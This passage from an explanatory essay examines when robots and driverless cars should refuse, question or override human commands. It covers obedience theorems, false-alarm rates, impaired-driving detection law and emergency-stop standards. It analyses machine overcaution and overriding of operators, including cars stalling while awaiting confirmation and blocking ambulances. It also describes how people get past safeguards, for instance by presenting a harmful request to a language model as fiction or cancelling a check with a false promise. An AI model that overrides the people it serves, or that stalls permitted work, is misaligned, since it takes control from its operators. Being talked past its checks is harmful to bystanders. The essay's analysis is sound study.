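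Mirsky also warns that people could get round a machine's safeguards by exploiting its ability to disobey. A passenger late for a flight might fake chest pains to make the car go faster. She suggests a second layer of protection for the disobedience mechanism itself.

### Which refusals a person may overrule

A machine can be wrong to refuse, so designers have to decide when the user may insist. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) proposes an answer for each type of reason for refusing.

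| Why the machine refuses | May the user insist? |
|---|---|
| It can't do the task | No |
| The task would endanger the user | Yes |
| The task would endanger other people or the surroundings | No |
| The task would damage the machine | In an emergency |
| The task is unethical, antisocial or illegal | Yes |
| The machine has more important work, or another machine should do the task | In an emergency |

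The machine has to justify its refusal, and a user who insists has to show that they have the authority and accept liability. If the task breaks a norm, the user also has to understand this and argue the point with the machine.

Briggs and colleagues illustrate the emergency rule with a rewritten scene from an Isaac Asimov story. An engineer sends a robot to fetch selenium, and the robot declines because corrosive vapours would damage it. The engineer then gives the crucial fact he had left out, that the crew can't restore power without the selenium and may die, so the robot goes.

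Slavkovik and colleagues are less consistent about danger to the user. They write that the operator should have no choice when obeying would cause direct, serious harm to the user or someone else, and one of their examples is a robot guide dog that refuses to cross in front of a speeding car. Yet under their table, the handler could insist, because the danger is mainly to her.

One could reconcile the two by letting users accept ordinary risks but not near-certain serious harm. Another way is to consider what the user knows. A blind handler who repeats "hop up" has probably not noticed the car, so her insistence isn't consent to the risk. If the robot tells her about the car and she still insists, she has a better claim to decide for herself. Slavkovik and colleagues require this kind of understanding when the user wants the machine to break a norm, but they don't apply it here.

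Their example of a user who accepts a risk is a surgeon who wants to take a risky approach that a medical robot refuses. The patient bears most of that risk, so according to the table the refusal should stand, unless the patient's consent counts.

The table is also oddly permissive about harm that isn't physical. In another of their examples, an assistant refuses to send phishing emails because doing so would be immoral. The user may overrule such a refusal, although the victims have not consented. If harm to other people is a good reason to deny the user a choice, that should presumably include fraud as well as injury.

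### Asking, waiting and proposing another plan

Besides obeying or refusing, a robot can ask the person to confirm an instruction, hold it until conditions change, or propose another plan. If the guide robot waits for the car to pass, the handler still gets what she asked for a few seconds later. Unlike a dog, the robot can also explain what it is waiting for. Mirsky and Stone recommend trying to resolve a conflict by talking before disobeying, unless the plan violates a strict standing objective. They would judge a robot partly by how many conflicts it resolves without disobeying.

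Briggs and Scheutz give an example in which a quick question would have prevented an accident. A distracted owner tells a robot to pour olive oil on the salad, without realising that the robot is still in the kitchen. It pours the oil onto the hot stove and starts a fire. If it had mentioned where it was and asked whether to pour, the owner would have said no.

Whether a robot should ask about a doubtful instruction depends on how much harm the delay would do. Suppose a robot estimates a 10% chance that an instruction is a mistake. Carrying out a mistaken instruction would do 50 units of harm, and refusing a correct one would do 10. The expected harm is then 5 units from obeying and 9 from refusing. If asking always gets the right answer and each second of delay does 1 unit of harm, the robot should ask when it expects a reply within five seconds and otherwise obey.

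In a moving car, even a short question may take so long that it has the same effect as a refusal, though nobody decided to refuse. If a passenger tells a car travelling at 108 km/h to take an exit 80 m ahead, and the car spends three seconds checking that she means it, it will travel 90 m in that time and miss the exit.

A robot that asks for confirmation also needs a rule for what to do if nobody answers. If its owner has told it to throw away a pile of papers, it can leave them where they are. If she has told it to take a smoking pan off the heat, it should probably do so without waiting.

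Checking instructions also takes time, so Slavkovik and colleagues suggest that a machine should do it only in certain circumstances, such as when an instruction interrupts a task or the machine's battery is low. They also imagine a car that refuses to let people drive at night after human drivers have had too many accidents in the dark. Such a car would judge each person by the record of drivers in general, so a careful driver would be barred from driving at night because of other people's crashes.

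Questions can also do harm when the request is plainly wrong. If someone tells a robot to steal a wallet and it asks which wallet, it seems willing to steal one. Briggs and colleagues cite what they regard as preliminary evidence from Williams and Jackson that asking for clarification of an improper request, instead of rejecting it, could badly influence the person who made it and bystanders. This suggests that a robot should question an instruction when it doubts what the person means, but refuse clearly when it understands the instruction and won't carry it out.

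### How people react to a refusal

People sometimes give way when a robot objects. Briggs and Scheutz had participants tell a Nao robot to knock down three towers of cans, including a red one it appeared to have just built. For one group, the robot obeyed every instruction, and everyone told it to knock down the red tower. For the other group, it protested three times, finally kneeling and making a sobbing noise, before it would comply, and 12 of 23 people left the red tower standing. The protests also dissuaded people in later versions that used a robot of a different shape or text instead of speech.

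In these experiments, a researcher controlled the robot, which objected by appealing to people's feelings. The robot had no feelings about the tower, and no one would have been hurt if the tower had fallen. The same appeals could dissuade someone from giving a sensible instruction, so a designer can learn little from their success about whether people recognise good reasons.

The wording of a refusal affects how people see the robot. Briggs and colleagues analysed the reactions of 58 people to videos of a Pepper robot teaching two players the game Battleship. One player leaves the room, and the other asks the robot to give him a hint or to check the absent player's wallet for money. The robot either responds with a mild question, such as whether the player is sure he should be asking, or rebukes him by saying the request is wrong.

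Participants found the rebuke much too harsh for the request for a hint, and they liked the robot clearly less after it. They found the mild question not harsh enough for the request about the wallet, but the evidence for this was weaker, and the robot's likeability didn't fall as it had after the rebuke. Briggs and colleagues conclude that a robot unsure how to phrase a refusal may do better to be too mild than too harsh, at least if the aim is for people to like it. But their participants were spectators, and someone whose own request the robot has just refused may react differently.

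In *When Robots Say No*, Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025) asked 54 people to rate written scenarios in which a robot received a risky instruction, such as lifting a crate above its rated capacity. On a scale from 1 to 7, average trust was 2.84 when the robot complied, 6.11 when it refused and expressed concern about people getting hurt, and 6.20 when it refused and offered a safer alternative. The participants were mostly young people in Ukraine. Because every scenario was clearly dangerous, the ratings can't show how much trust a robot loses when it refuses a safe instruction.

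Kuzmenko and Shvai used these ratings to build a simulated test of disobedience. At each step, the robot can comply, refuse in one of four styles, ask for clarification or propose an alternative. A program that always complied caused harm on 70% of risky instructions, and one that refused whenever the estimated risk exceeded a fixed threshold caused harm on 26%. Programs trained by trial and error caused harm on less than 2% with the kinds of simulated people they had trained with, and on 8% to 11% in stress tests with unfamiliar kinds.

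When Kuzmenko and Shvai removed the robot's options to ask questions and propose alternatives, harm rose from 1.7% to 5.0% with familiar partners. A score for how well the robot's refusals matched the cases that called for one fell from 0.81 to 0.46, where 1 is perfect. However, the simulation gives every question the same small penalty regardless of how urgent the task is, so the test leaves out the main drawback of asking, which is delay when time is short.

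Its results on trust also depend heavily on its assumptions. The simulated person's trust rises by a fixed amount whenever the robot explains a refusal, so it is unsurprising that explanations help sustain trust. The formula for the robot's threshold is also puzzling. Kuzmenko and Shvai say that low trust raises the threshold and makes refusal more likely, but a robot that refuses when risk exceeds a threshold should refuse less often as the threshold rises.

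### When a language model makes the decision

None of these experiments used a language model to decide whether to refuse, so they can't show how often a robot controlled by one would obey a dangerous instruction. Mirsky describes how users get round a language model's safety rules by presenting a harmful request as hypothetical or as part of a story, a weakness that might carry over from chatbots to robots. Somebody might tell a robot that the knife is a stage prop or that the person in its path is a mannequin. If the robot acted on that claim, it would do real damage.

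Briggs and colleagues advise against relying on language models to phrase refusals, because people are very sensitive to wording and the models may produce inaccurate or immoral text. They were writing about models of GPT-3's generation, which were far weaker than current ones. They also argue that a robot needs explicit principles to justify its decisions. Current models can readily state a principle, but it may not be what led them to refuse.

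A separate check on the robot's movements would help, because it wouldn't depend on how well the model understood the conversation. The Nao's sonar did something like this, detecting the edge of the table whatever the person told the robot. But its designers also let a spoken promise cancel the robot's refusal. If a language model could cancel such a check, a person could get past it with a false promise.

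## When overriding a person is justified

Whether a robot should give way to someone who insists depends on whether it had good reason to override them in the first place. The general case for overriding has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People sometimes give commands that work against their own aims or endanger others.
2. A machine can sometimes tell when they have done so.
3. Acting on the better estimate of what to do does more good than acting on the worse one.
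4. A machine should therefore sometimes act against a command.

The first premise is hard to dispute, since nobody who hits the accelerator instead of the brake wants the car to speed up. The other two need more support.

### The theorems about obedience

Milli and colleagues formalized this argument mathematically. In their model, a person gives a robot an order at each step, and the robot decides whether to follow it. Both want to satisfy the person's preferences, which are represented as weights on features of the outcome, such as speed or comfort. Only the person knows the weights, so the robot has to infer them from the orders.

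Milli and colleagues define a robot's obedience as the probability that it follows an order, and its autonomy advantage as the extra value it achieves, on average, compared with following the order. A robot that always obeys has an advantage of zero, so a robot must sometimes disobey its operator's orders to improve on them.

Their first theorem is that the autonomy advantage is never negative for a robot that weighs every possible set of preferences by its probability and takes the action with the highest expected value. The proof is that following the order is always one of the robot's options, and the robot picks a different one only if that has a higher expected value.

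In the earlier example, a robot has to go left or right and is 70% sure its operator wants to go right. If she is so erratic that she names the direction she wants only 52.5% of the time, obeying her takes her the right way 52.5% of the time, while always going right does so 70% of the time. The autonomy advantage is the difference, 0.175. If she names the direction she wants 88% of the time, the robot does best to follow her first order, even if that order is to go left, so its advantage on that order is zero.

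The advantage later rises above zero. Suppose the reliable operator orders the robot to go right and later, at the same junction, to go left. The two orders cancel out, so the robot is 70% sure again and overrides the second one. More generally, another theorem shows that the best possible robot always obeys if and only if the person never makes a mistake. Every order from such a person reveals the best action, but when a person sometimes makes mistakes, the robot eventually learns enough to recognise some of them.

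Milli and colleagues assume that preferences are fixed, so the robot in the same example would treat the operator's change of mind as an error.

Another theorem shows that if a robot's estimate eventually settles on the person's true preferences, then in the long run the robot gains the largest possible advantage and obeys an order only when it is the best one. This advantage is larger when the person is more erratic, but the robot also takes longer to reach it, because erratic orders are poor evidence of what the person wants.

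Since early estimates of a person's preferences are poor, Milli and colleagues also looked for a robot that would be obedient at the start. They found that a robot that adopts whatever preferences make the person's orders most probable follows the first order whenever some set of preferences would make that order the best choice. It therefore follows every first order that any robot acting on an estimate of the person's preferences would follow. A robot that starts with a belief about those preferences may refuse a sensible first order, as the left-or-right robot does with its erratic operator.

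However, some sensible orders do not fit any preferences the robot can represent. Suppose a robot can bring its owner no biscuits, one biscuit or two, and its model of the owner's preferences considers only the number of biscuits. In this model, someone who likes biscuits should want two and someone who dislikes them should want none. One biscuit is never the best choice, so the robot will not follow an order for one.

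### Where the theorems stop

The guarantee of a positive advantage holds only if the robot's model of the person is right. Suppose a car's owner tells it to hurry on 20 dry days and to slow down on five snowy ones. A car whose model leaves out road grip infers that she likes speed and sometimes makes mistakes. On the next snowy day it overrides her order to slow down, which an obedient car would have followed.

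In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots with missing features did worse than an always obedient robot because they obeyed less often than they should have. The researchers write that "the autonomy advantage can easily become the rebellion regret." Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more often than they needed to but still did better than the always obedient robot. More features give a robot more ways to make sense of an order. For example, the biscuit robot would accept an order for one biscuit if it could also represent a wish not to spoil dinner. Designers should therefore prefer a model with too many features to one with too few.

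The simulations used randomly generated preferences and options, with no human participants, so they don't establish how large these effects would be in a real kitchen or car. The simplified model behind the theorems also treats each decision as independent of the next, so it leaves out the most serious errors, such as driving off a cliff, after which the robot gets no further orders to learn from.

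Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err towards obedience for now. The robot could go through the initial period of obedience in which it tests its own model, or it could obey blindly with a probability that gradually shrinks to zero. The second method makes the robot more obedient early on without reducing its eventual advantage.

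### How often an alarm is right

The second premise, that a machine can tell when a person has made a mistake, is an empirical claim. Even an accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms, because dangerous mistakes are rare.

Suppose one command in 1,000 is a dangerous mistake, and a detector catches 99% of these but also flags 1% of harmless commands. Out of 100,000 commands, it flags 99 of the 100 dangerous ones and 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only 99 of its 1,098 alarms, or about 9%, are for dangerous commands.

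A machine that overrides on every alarm will therefore override about ten people wrongly for each mistake it prevents. This is worthwhile only if a missed mistake costs more than ten times as much as a wrong override. The ratio changes with the detector and with how common mistakes are:

| Dangerous mistakes | Share caught | Harmless commands flagged | Alarms that are right | How many times worse a missed mistake must be |
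|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 1% | 9% | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100% | 1% | 9% | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 0.1% | 50% | 1 |
| 1 in 100 | 99% | 1% | 50% | 1 |
| 1 in 10 | 99% | 1% | 92% | 0.1 |

Catching every mistake barely helps, because false alarms come from harmless commands, which far outnumber mistaken ones. Designers can do more by reducing false alarms, or by having the robot intervene only in situations where mistakes are common, as emergency braking does.

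A crash is easily ten times as harmful as a few seconds of unnecessary braking. That ratio is much harder to reach if the override strands someone far from home. Asking a question does less harm than refusing a command, so a machine can be justified in asking even when most of its alarms are wrong. But people who get ten pointless questions for every useful one will probably start answering without thinking.

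### Risks to oneself and to others

This calculation adds up harms regardless of who bears them. Overriding people for their own good is paternalism, and many people object to it even when it would make them better off.

Slavkovik and colleagues give the example of an assistant robot that refuses to fetch its owner a beer because the owner is an alcoholic. Milli and colleagues' theorems don't directly support this refusal. Their robot tries to satisfy a person's preferences, not improve their health, and asking for a beer every evening is strong evidence of wanting one. To justify the refusal, a designer would have to claim that the owner really wants to stop drinking and that each request is a lapse. That may be true, and the best evidence for it would be an earlier instruction from the owner to refuse such requests. Without such an instruction, the robot is imposing somebody else's idea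 of how the owner should live.

A similar argument applies to risks that people knowingly accept. Suppose a wheelchair user wants to go down a steep path to the beach. The wheelchair may be able to estimate her chance of falling, but not how much she wants to reach the sea. If both a fall and a wrong refusal would harm only her, she is in the best position to compare them. This supports Slavkovik and colleagues' rule that users may overrule a refusal that protects only them.

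A person's acceptance of a risk is a weaker reason against overriding them when the source of the danger also impairs their judgement. A drunk man may sincerely accept the risk of driving home, but alcohol has impaired his ability to assess it.

A drunk driver can't accept the risk on behalf of other road users. Slavkovik and colleagues consider danger to bystanders a clearer ground for refusing, since bystanders can neither consent to the risk nor override the machine. But not every risk to others can be enough, because every car journey puts somebody at risk. There has to be a threshold, and it matters who sets it. The usual legal limit for US drivers is 0.08 grams of alcohol per decilitre of blood, though Utah has lowered its own to 0.05. Citizens can argue about those numbers and vote to change them, which they can't do with a threshold hidden in a manufacturer's software.

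Operators may also know things that the machine can't sense. A designer who estimates the harm of a wrong override from typical false alarms will underestimate it, because a person with an unusual reason tends to give an unusual command, which a detector is likely to flag. A lane sensor may flag a driver as drunk when he is weaving between potholes, and stopping him might delay him by an hour. It may also flag a driver who is swerving around fallen branches to escape a wildfire, and stopping him could kill him.

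Machines can also have information that people don't, and sometimes nothing the operator knows could justify the command. A fighter pilot has practically no good reason to fly into the ground. But there are many good reasons to drive erratically for a few seconds, so a machine needs stronger evidence before overriding a driver, or a way for the driver to explain.

### Judging the driver instead of the command

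Unlike emergency braking, an alcohol detection system assesses the driver. It blocks an ordinary command, starting the car, only because of the driver's condition.

An established example of a machine overriding its operator is the ignition interlock, which lets a car start only if the driver blows into a tube and the breath is free of alcohol. ACLU, EFF and EPIC's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2024), a submission by three US civil liberties and privacy groups, cites a 2021 count of 44 states with some form of interlock requirement for people convicted of drunk driving. NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), a report to Congress, describes the devices as proven to prevent drunk driving among people with earlier convictions.

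Interlocks combine two grounds for overriding a driver. The driver's record determines who has to take the test, and the driver's present state determines whether the car starts. Testing only drivers with a record also makes the alarms more reliable. If convicted drivers tried to drive drunk once in every 50 starts, a detector with the 99% and 1% rates from before would be right in 67% of its alarms, not 9%. The restriction is also easier to defend than one on people who have done nothing wrong, because a court has already convicted these drivers.

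The US Congress went much further in 2021. Section 24220 of the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act directed NHTSA to require technology in new passenger vehicles that detects signs of impairment in how a person drives, a blood alcohol level at or above the legal limit, or both. The technology must then "prevent or limit motor vehicle operation". It must work passively, without the driver doing anything, and it would check every driver, whatever their record.

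The law is meant to prevent drunk-driving deaths. According to NHTSA, 12,429 people died in 2023 in crashes involving a driver over the legal alcohol limit, about 30% of all US road deaths. That total includes the impaired drivers, so the argument that they endanger others doesn't apply to every death.

### Whether the detectors are good enough

NHTSA cites estimates of 227 billion driving trips a year in the US and 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving. The figures come from different years, but about one trip in 1,800 appears to involve an impaired driver. If a detector correctly classified 99.9% of both sober and impaired drivers, it would correctly stop about 127 million trips a year and wrongly stop about 227 million, so only 36% of its alarms would be right.

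NHTSA says that 99.9% accuracy could lead to "millions to tens of millions" of errors a year, counting both sober drivers stopped and impaired drivers missed. A 0.1% error rate over 227 billion trips would produce 227 million errors, and the agency doesn't explain the difference.

NHTSA's figures allow an estimate of how harmful a wrong override could be before it outweighed the benefit. The agency estimates that deaths in these crashes cost society about $165 billion in 2023, or about $1,300 per impaired trip. With 99.9% accuracy, the detector would stop 1.8 sober drivers for each impaired one, so it would be worthwhile if a wrong stop cost less than about $730 on average. With 99% accuracy, it would stop 18, and the limit would fall to about $70. Few wrong stops would cost $730, but a missed shift at work could easily cost more than $70.

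This rough estimate leaves out injuries, which would strengthen the case for the technology, and drunk drivers who find another car when theirs won't start, which would weaken it. It also assumes that making other people safer can offset the harm to a sober person who misses a medical appointment, a trade that critics of paternalism and mass monitoring may reject.

Existing technology is far from either figure. NHTSA says it knows of no system claimed to come close to 99.9% accuracy, and that the error rate around the legal limit would be "unacceptably high". Many errors near the limit are unavoidable, because a sensor has to separate a driver at 0.079 from one at 0.081. NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2023), an advance notice requesting public comment, raised the possibility of starting with a limit of 0.15. That would reduce false alarms and target the most heavily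 impaired drivers, but it would allow anyone between 0.08 and 0.15 to drive. The agency also asked whether people who have been drinking but are under the limit might conclude that it is safe to drive because the car starts.

Each method of detecting drunk drivers has problems. A breath sensor has to distinguish the driver's breath from a drunk passenger's, and mouthwash or hand sanitiser might set it off. A touch sensor that shines infrared light into the skin may not work through gloves, and a sober passenger could press it instead. Cameras and steering sensors can misclassify a tired driver as drunk. This error matters because a warning might persuade a tired driver to take a break, but a drunk driver might ignore it or drive more dangerously. Lane-keeping assistance could also hide the weaving that the system is meant to detect.

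A false alarm is usually more harmful once the car is moving. If the system keeps the car from moving before a trip, the car usually stays somewhere safe. NHTSA warns that stopping a moving car in its lane could have serious unintended consequences for the driver and for people in the cars behind. A system that judges people by how they drive has this problem because it can't judge them until they are driving.

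### The state of the law in late 2026

Congress set a deadline of 15 November 2024 for a final rule and allowed up to three more years if NHTSA could not yet write an adequate standard. The agency's January 2024 advance notice drew more than 3,000 comments. Its February 2026 report gives no date for a rule. The Blaze's *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (2026), a column critical of the law, reports that NHTSA had still not formally proposed a rule as of 24 October. The requirement should generally take effect two or three years after NHTSA issues a final rule.

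Opponents call the technology a "kill switch". Mondaq's *The Government Mandated “Kill Switch” Coming To A Vehicle Near You* (2026) reports that a House of Representatives attempt to defund the law failed in January 2026, and that a bill to repeal it has stalled. Hughes (2026), in *Car 'Kill Switches' Aren't Coming In 2027*, rejects the rumour that the government will be able to turn off people's cars remotely in 2027. The law gives no agency that power. Software in the car would make the decision, though Mondaq points out that this still takes the decision away from the driver.

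What happens to the data also affects whether the override is justified. The *HALT Fact Sheet* (2026) from Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD) opposes any technology that gives the police or government access to the data. The ACLU, EFF and EPIC want a design that makes it technically impossible for the data to leave the car. Keeping a car parked for a night requires less proof than punishing its driver. If the system also reported each alarm to the police or an insurer, a false alarm would harm a sober driver much more than a missed trip would, so the detector would have to be correspondingly more accurate.

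### Errors that fall on the same people

An average error rate can hide large differences between drivers. Suppose a detector wrongly stops 0.1% of sober trips on average, but the rate is 0.05% for nine drivers in ten and 0.55% for the tenth. If each driver makes 1,000 sober trips a year, the detector would wrongly stop each of the nine about once every two years and the tenth five or six times a year.

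Systems that detect impaired drivers could plausibly be less accurate for some groups of people than for others. ACLU, EFF and EPIC warn that a sensor that measures alcohol through the skin might be less accurate for people with dark skin, as researchers have found with pulse oximeters, which measure oxygen in the blood. Diabetes can produce acetone in the breath, which a breathalyser may register as alcohol. In 2023, NHTSA asked how the technology could account for facial differences, chronic health conditions and adapted vehicles, and whether some signs of impairment might produce false alarms in older drivers. These are concerns about systems still in development, not measured error rates.

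Systems that judge behaviour face a similar difficulty. Virginia Tech's *Driver monitoring technologies could address one of the biggest traffic safety issues* (2026) quotes the transport safety researcher Miguel Perez: "Anything that deviates from normal is a potential target for detection." Somebody with a drooping eyelid or a tremor may deviate from normal but still drive safely. The car could instead compare drivers with their own usual behaviour, but it would then have to store data about their bodies and habits, which worries the privacy groups.

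The ACLU, EFF and EPIC want the accuracy rates and any discriminatory effects made public. They suggest that NHTSA could collect drivers' reports of false alarms and test the systems further with volunteers. Tests with volunteers would be especially useful for finding missed cases, since an impaired driver whom the system fails to detect is usually discovered only after a police stop or a crash.

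A robot that learns whom to check could create unequal errors of its own. Slavkovik and colleagues describe a machine that examines a random selection of commands and learns which situations, tasks and users need closer checking. If it then checks one group of users more often, it will find more of that group's mistakes, even if its members make no more than anyone else. Unless the robot keeps checking a random selection of everyone's commands, its records will seem to confirm that the group is less reliable.

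### When the argument holds

For the argument to support a particular override, four conditions have to hold:

1. The machine's model covers the reasons a person might have for the command, or the person has a quick way to supply a missing one.
2. Given how rare mistakes are, the machine's alarms are right often enough to justify the harm done by the wrong ones.
3. The danger falls on people who haven't accepted it, or on an operator who can't currently judge it or asked in advance for protection.
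4. A wrong override leaves everyone reasonably safe and doesn't repeatedly burden the same people.

An alcohol interlock for a convicted drunk driver comes close to meeting all four conditions, though a false reading could strand somebody in an emergency. The robot that refuses to fetch a beer fails the third condition unless its owner asked it to refuse. Passive alcohol detection in every car could meet the third, but today's sensors fail the second, and nobody has shown that they would meet the fourth.

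If an override fails one of these conditions, a milder response may still be justified. A car that detects signs that its driver is drunk could show a warning before the trip or limit its speed, either of which would inconvenience a sober driver much less than refusing to start. However, a warning depends on the judgement of the person who may be impaired, and a slow car can still hit a pedestrian.

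## Why stop commands are treated differently from commands to act

The four conditions for a justified override apply to commands to act. For stop commands, designers usually follow a simpler rule, that the robot must always obey. The Nao robot could refuse to walk off a table without breaking any machine safety rule, but a factory robot that weighed whether to obey its stop button would fail the basic international standard for such buttons.

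### How an emergency stop works

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (ISO 13850, 2015) requires an emergency stop to begin with a single human action, such as pressing a red button. The stop must always be available and must override everything else the machine is doing, except other protective functions such as releasing a trapped person or suppressing a fire.

ISO calls for a stop button designed so that the decision to press it "does not require the consideration of the resultant effects". The designer has to consider those effects in advance, by choosing how quickly the machine slows down, in what order its parts shut off and what has to keep running. For example, a magnetic chuck holds a piece of metal in place while a machine cuts it. If pressing the button cut power to both the magnet and the cutter, the metal could fly off.

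After someone presses the button, the stop stays in force until a person deliberately resets it. No start command works before then, and the reset itself must not start the machine. Suppose a worker hits the button because a colleague's sleeve has caught in a roller. If somebody else then resets the button out of habit, the roller stays still until someone gives a separate start command.

Machines can stop in different ways. The standard for machines' electrical equipment, IEC 60204-1, defines three stop categories, which the robot maker Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* summarises:

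| Category | How the machine stops | Power afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It loses power immediately | Off |
| 1 | It slows down under control | Off once it has stopped |
| 2 | It slows down under control | On |

A category 0 stop relies on the least equipment, so it can work even if the control program has crashed. But the motors can't guide a robot arm while it slows, so the arm may leave its planned path. Category 1 keeps the arm under control but needs working motors and electronics for a moment longer. Category 2 suits routine pauses because the arm can hold its position and resume quickly. However, a fault could move an arm that still has power. For this reason, an emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1, as iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery* notes in its summary of the 2006 edition of ISO 13850.

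### The enabling switch

People sometimes have to stand within a robot's reach while it moves, typically to teach it a new movement. ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, covers this situation. Its 2025 revision incorporated earlier guidance on robots that share a workspace with people and added cybersecurity requirements.

The person teaching the robot holds a control with a three-position enabling switch. The robot can move only while they keep the switch pressed to its middle position, and it stops if they let go or squeeze harder. Somebody who faints will probably let go, while somebody who is startled or gets an electric shock may clench their hand. After a hard squeeze, the person has to release the switch completely and press it to the middle position again before the robot can move. Even then, the robot needs a separate command to start moving.

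The switch is a crude check on the operator's present state. Panic can only take away the robot's permission to move, whereas a panicked driver who presses the accelerator instead of the brake makes the car speed up.

The enabling switch needs no record of the operator and no estimate of what they want. But it detects only an unusual grip, so it can't help an operator who is calmly making a mistake. An operator tired of holding the switch could also defeat it by taping it in the middle position.

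### Testing the argument for the rule

The argument for always obeying a stop command has four premises. Stopping is usually safe. The machine can obey a stop without working out what the person intends. A stop limits the harm from a bad command, and somebody can restart the machine if the stop was a mistake. A stop also works even when the machine's model of the situation is wrong, which is often when people need it most.

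If these premises hold, the operator's reliability hardly matters. Suppose ignoring a necessary stop would do 100 units of harm and obeying an unnecessary one would do 1. Obeying is then better whenever the chance that the stop is necessary is above about 1%, so the machine should obey even an operator whose stops are necessary only one time in 20. But if an unnecessary stop would do 50 units of harm, as it might on a motorway, the threshold rises to one in three, and the machine has to estimate the operator's reliability.

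Stopping a machine is safe only if the machine is safe at rest. ISO 13850 does not require an emergency stop on machines where it would not reduce the risk, and the same reasoning applies to an airliner in flight, which needs forward speed to stay up. A small drone can stop travelling and hover with its motors running, but if it cuts the power at a height of 50 m, it hits the ground at about 110 km/h, ignoring air resistance.

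In surgery, the right way to stop can change from one minute to the next. A robot that has just clamped an artery should keep its grip, because opening the clamp would let the patient bleed. If the robot has a needle in the wall of a beating heart, locking the arm could tear the heart as it moves, so the arm should yield.

An immediate stop on a level crossing could be fatal. Suppose a driverless car enters a crossing 15 m wide at 10 m/s, and a nervous passenger tells it to stop. If it brakes immediately at 5 m/s², it stops after 10 m, on the tracks. If it drives on for two seconds before braking, it stops well clear of them. That delay overrides the stop command, and almost any passenger would want it.

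Braking to a safe stop can also hurt people. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* (2026) describes a TechCrunch report, based on incomplete workplace data, on injuries to people who test driverless cars. Sudden braking was the most common cause, often because the car had reacted to debris that wasn't there.

The premise about intent holds best for a stop button, which has one meaning. Someone who says "stop" to a household robot may want it to stop talking, stop the task or stop moving. The robot can do all three and then ask. In a driverless taxi the ambiguity matters more, because the passenger may mean "stop here" or "stop at the next safe place".

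The premise about wrong models is true of a simple power cut, which doesn't depend on the program's judgement or its incentives to avoid shutdown. It is less true of a more sophisticated stop, such as driving clear of the level crossing before braking, because the car has to recognise the crossing. If it wrongly detects one, it will keep going when the passenger tells it to stop for a child in the road.

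In October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. The Cruise car stopped, but it had misclassified the collision, so it tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 m. Staying where it was would have been safer than moving to what its program treated as a safer place.

### Driverless cars that stopped in the way

An unnecessary stop does little harm if nobody needs the space the machine occupies and someone can soon restart it. In San Francisco on 20 December 2025, many driverless cars stopped in spaces that others needed, and nobody could restart them soon.

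That day, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops but occasionally ask for confirmation before they go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many requests came at once that the answers were delayed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

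Suppose 829 cars each ask a question after every ten minutes of driving, and 20 remote staff each answer two questions a minute. The staff can handle 40 questions a minute, but the cars would ask about 83 if none were waiting. The queue grows until about 430 cars, more than half the fleet, are stopped at any time, each waiting about 11 minutes for an answer. The cautious rule each car follows would cause little trouble if only one car were asking.

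Waymo's real fleet did better than this. SFMTA's filing *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) repeats figures Waymo disclosed. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars in the affected area had 1,593 stoppages of more than two minutes. In 96% of these, the car eventually drove on without anyone having to fetch it. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times.

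Some of the stoppages held up emergency crews. SFMTA describes an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late after a disabled Waymo blocked its way, and a fire crew that had to move a Waymo at the burning substation before other units could get through. Emergency dispatchers called the company's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reports that at 5:46 p.m. the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive that a car was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire.

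The filing describes the limits of this evidence. Driverless cars featured in 42 reported incidents between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday, but the city keeps its records to run emergency services, not to measure the effect of driverless cars. The power cut itself also caused delays, and most of that day's extra emergency calls were unrelated to Waymo. However, busy staff probably left many incidents unrecorded.

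Waymo suspended the service at 5:55 p.m., but this didn't immediately clear the streets. The city received the most reports between 6 and 8 p.m. Waymo told the cars to pull over and park so that it could bring them back to its depots in waves.

Three weeks later in Austin, the Waymo was right to stop for a school bus but wrong to drive on. Stopping was the better response to uncertainty there but often the worse one in the other city, mostly because of differences in who was nearby and what they needed.

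A shared fault can also stop many cars at once without any query to remote staff, whereas human drivers rarely all make the same mistake at the same time. On 31 March 2026, more than 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis froze in Wuhan, some of them on elevated roads, and trapped passengers for up to two hours, according to Gioino (2026). Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) reports that police blamed a "system failure". Caixin Global (2026) adds that the suspected failure triggered safety stops and that minor collisions occurred, though police reported no injuries.

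In the US, the problem is not limited to power cuts. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers* describes a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders, including by driving into emergency scenes and blocking ambulances. After a shooting in Austin on 1 March 2026, a Waymo blocked an ambulance's path and forced it to change route, and a police officer later moved the car by hand, according to Centrum.cz's *Samořídící auta porušují zákony a blokují záchranáře*.

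### Going to the safest reachable state

Because stopping can be dangerous, vehicle designers often replace "stop" with "go to the safest state you can reach". An aircraft might land at the nearest suitable airport, and a driverless car might pull into a parking space or over to the kerb. The machine needs a ranking of possible states and an estimate of the danger of reaching each one.

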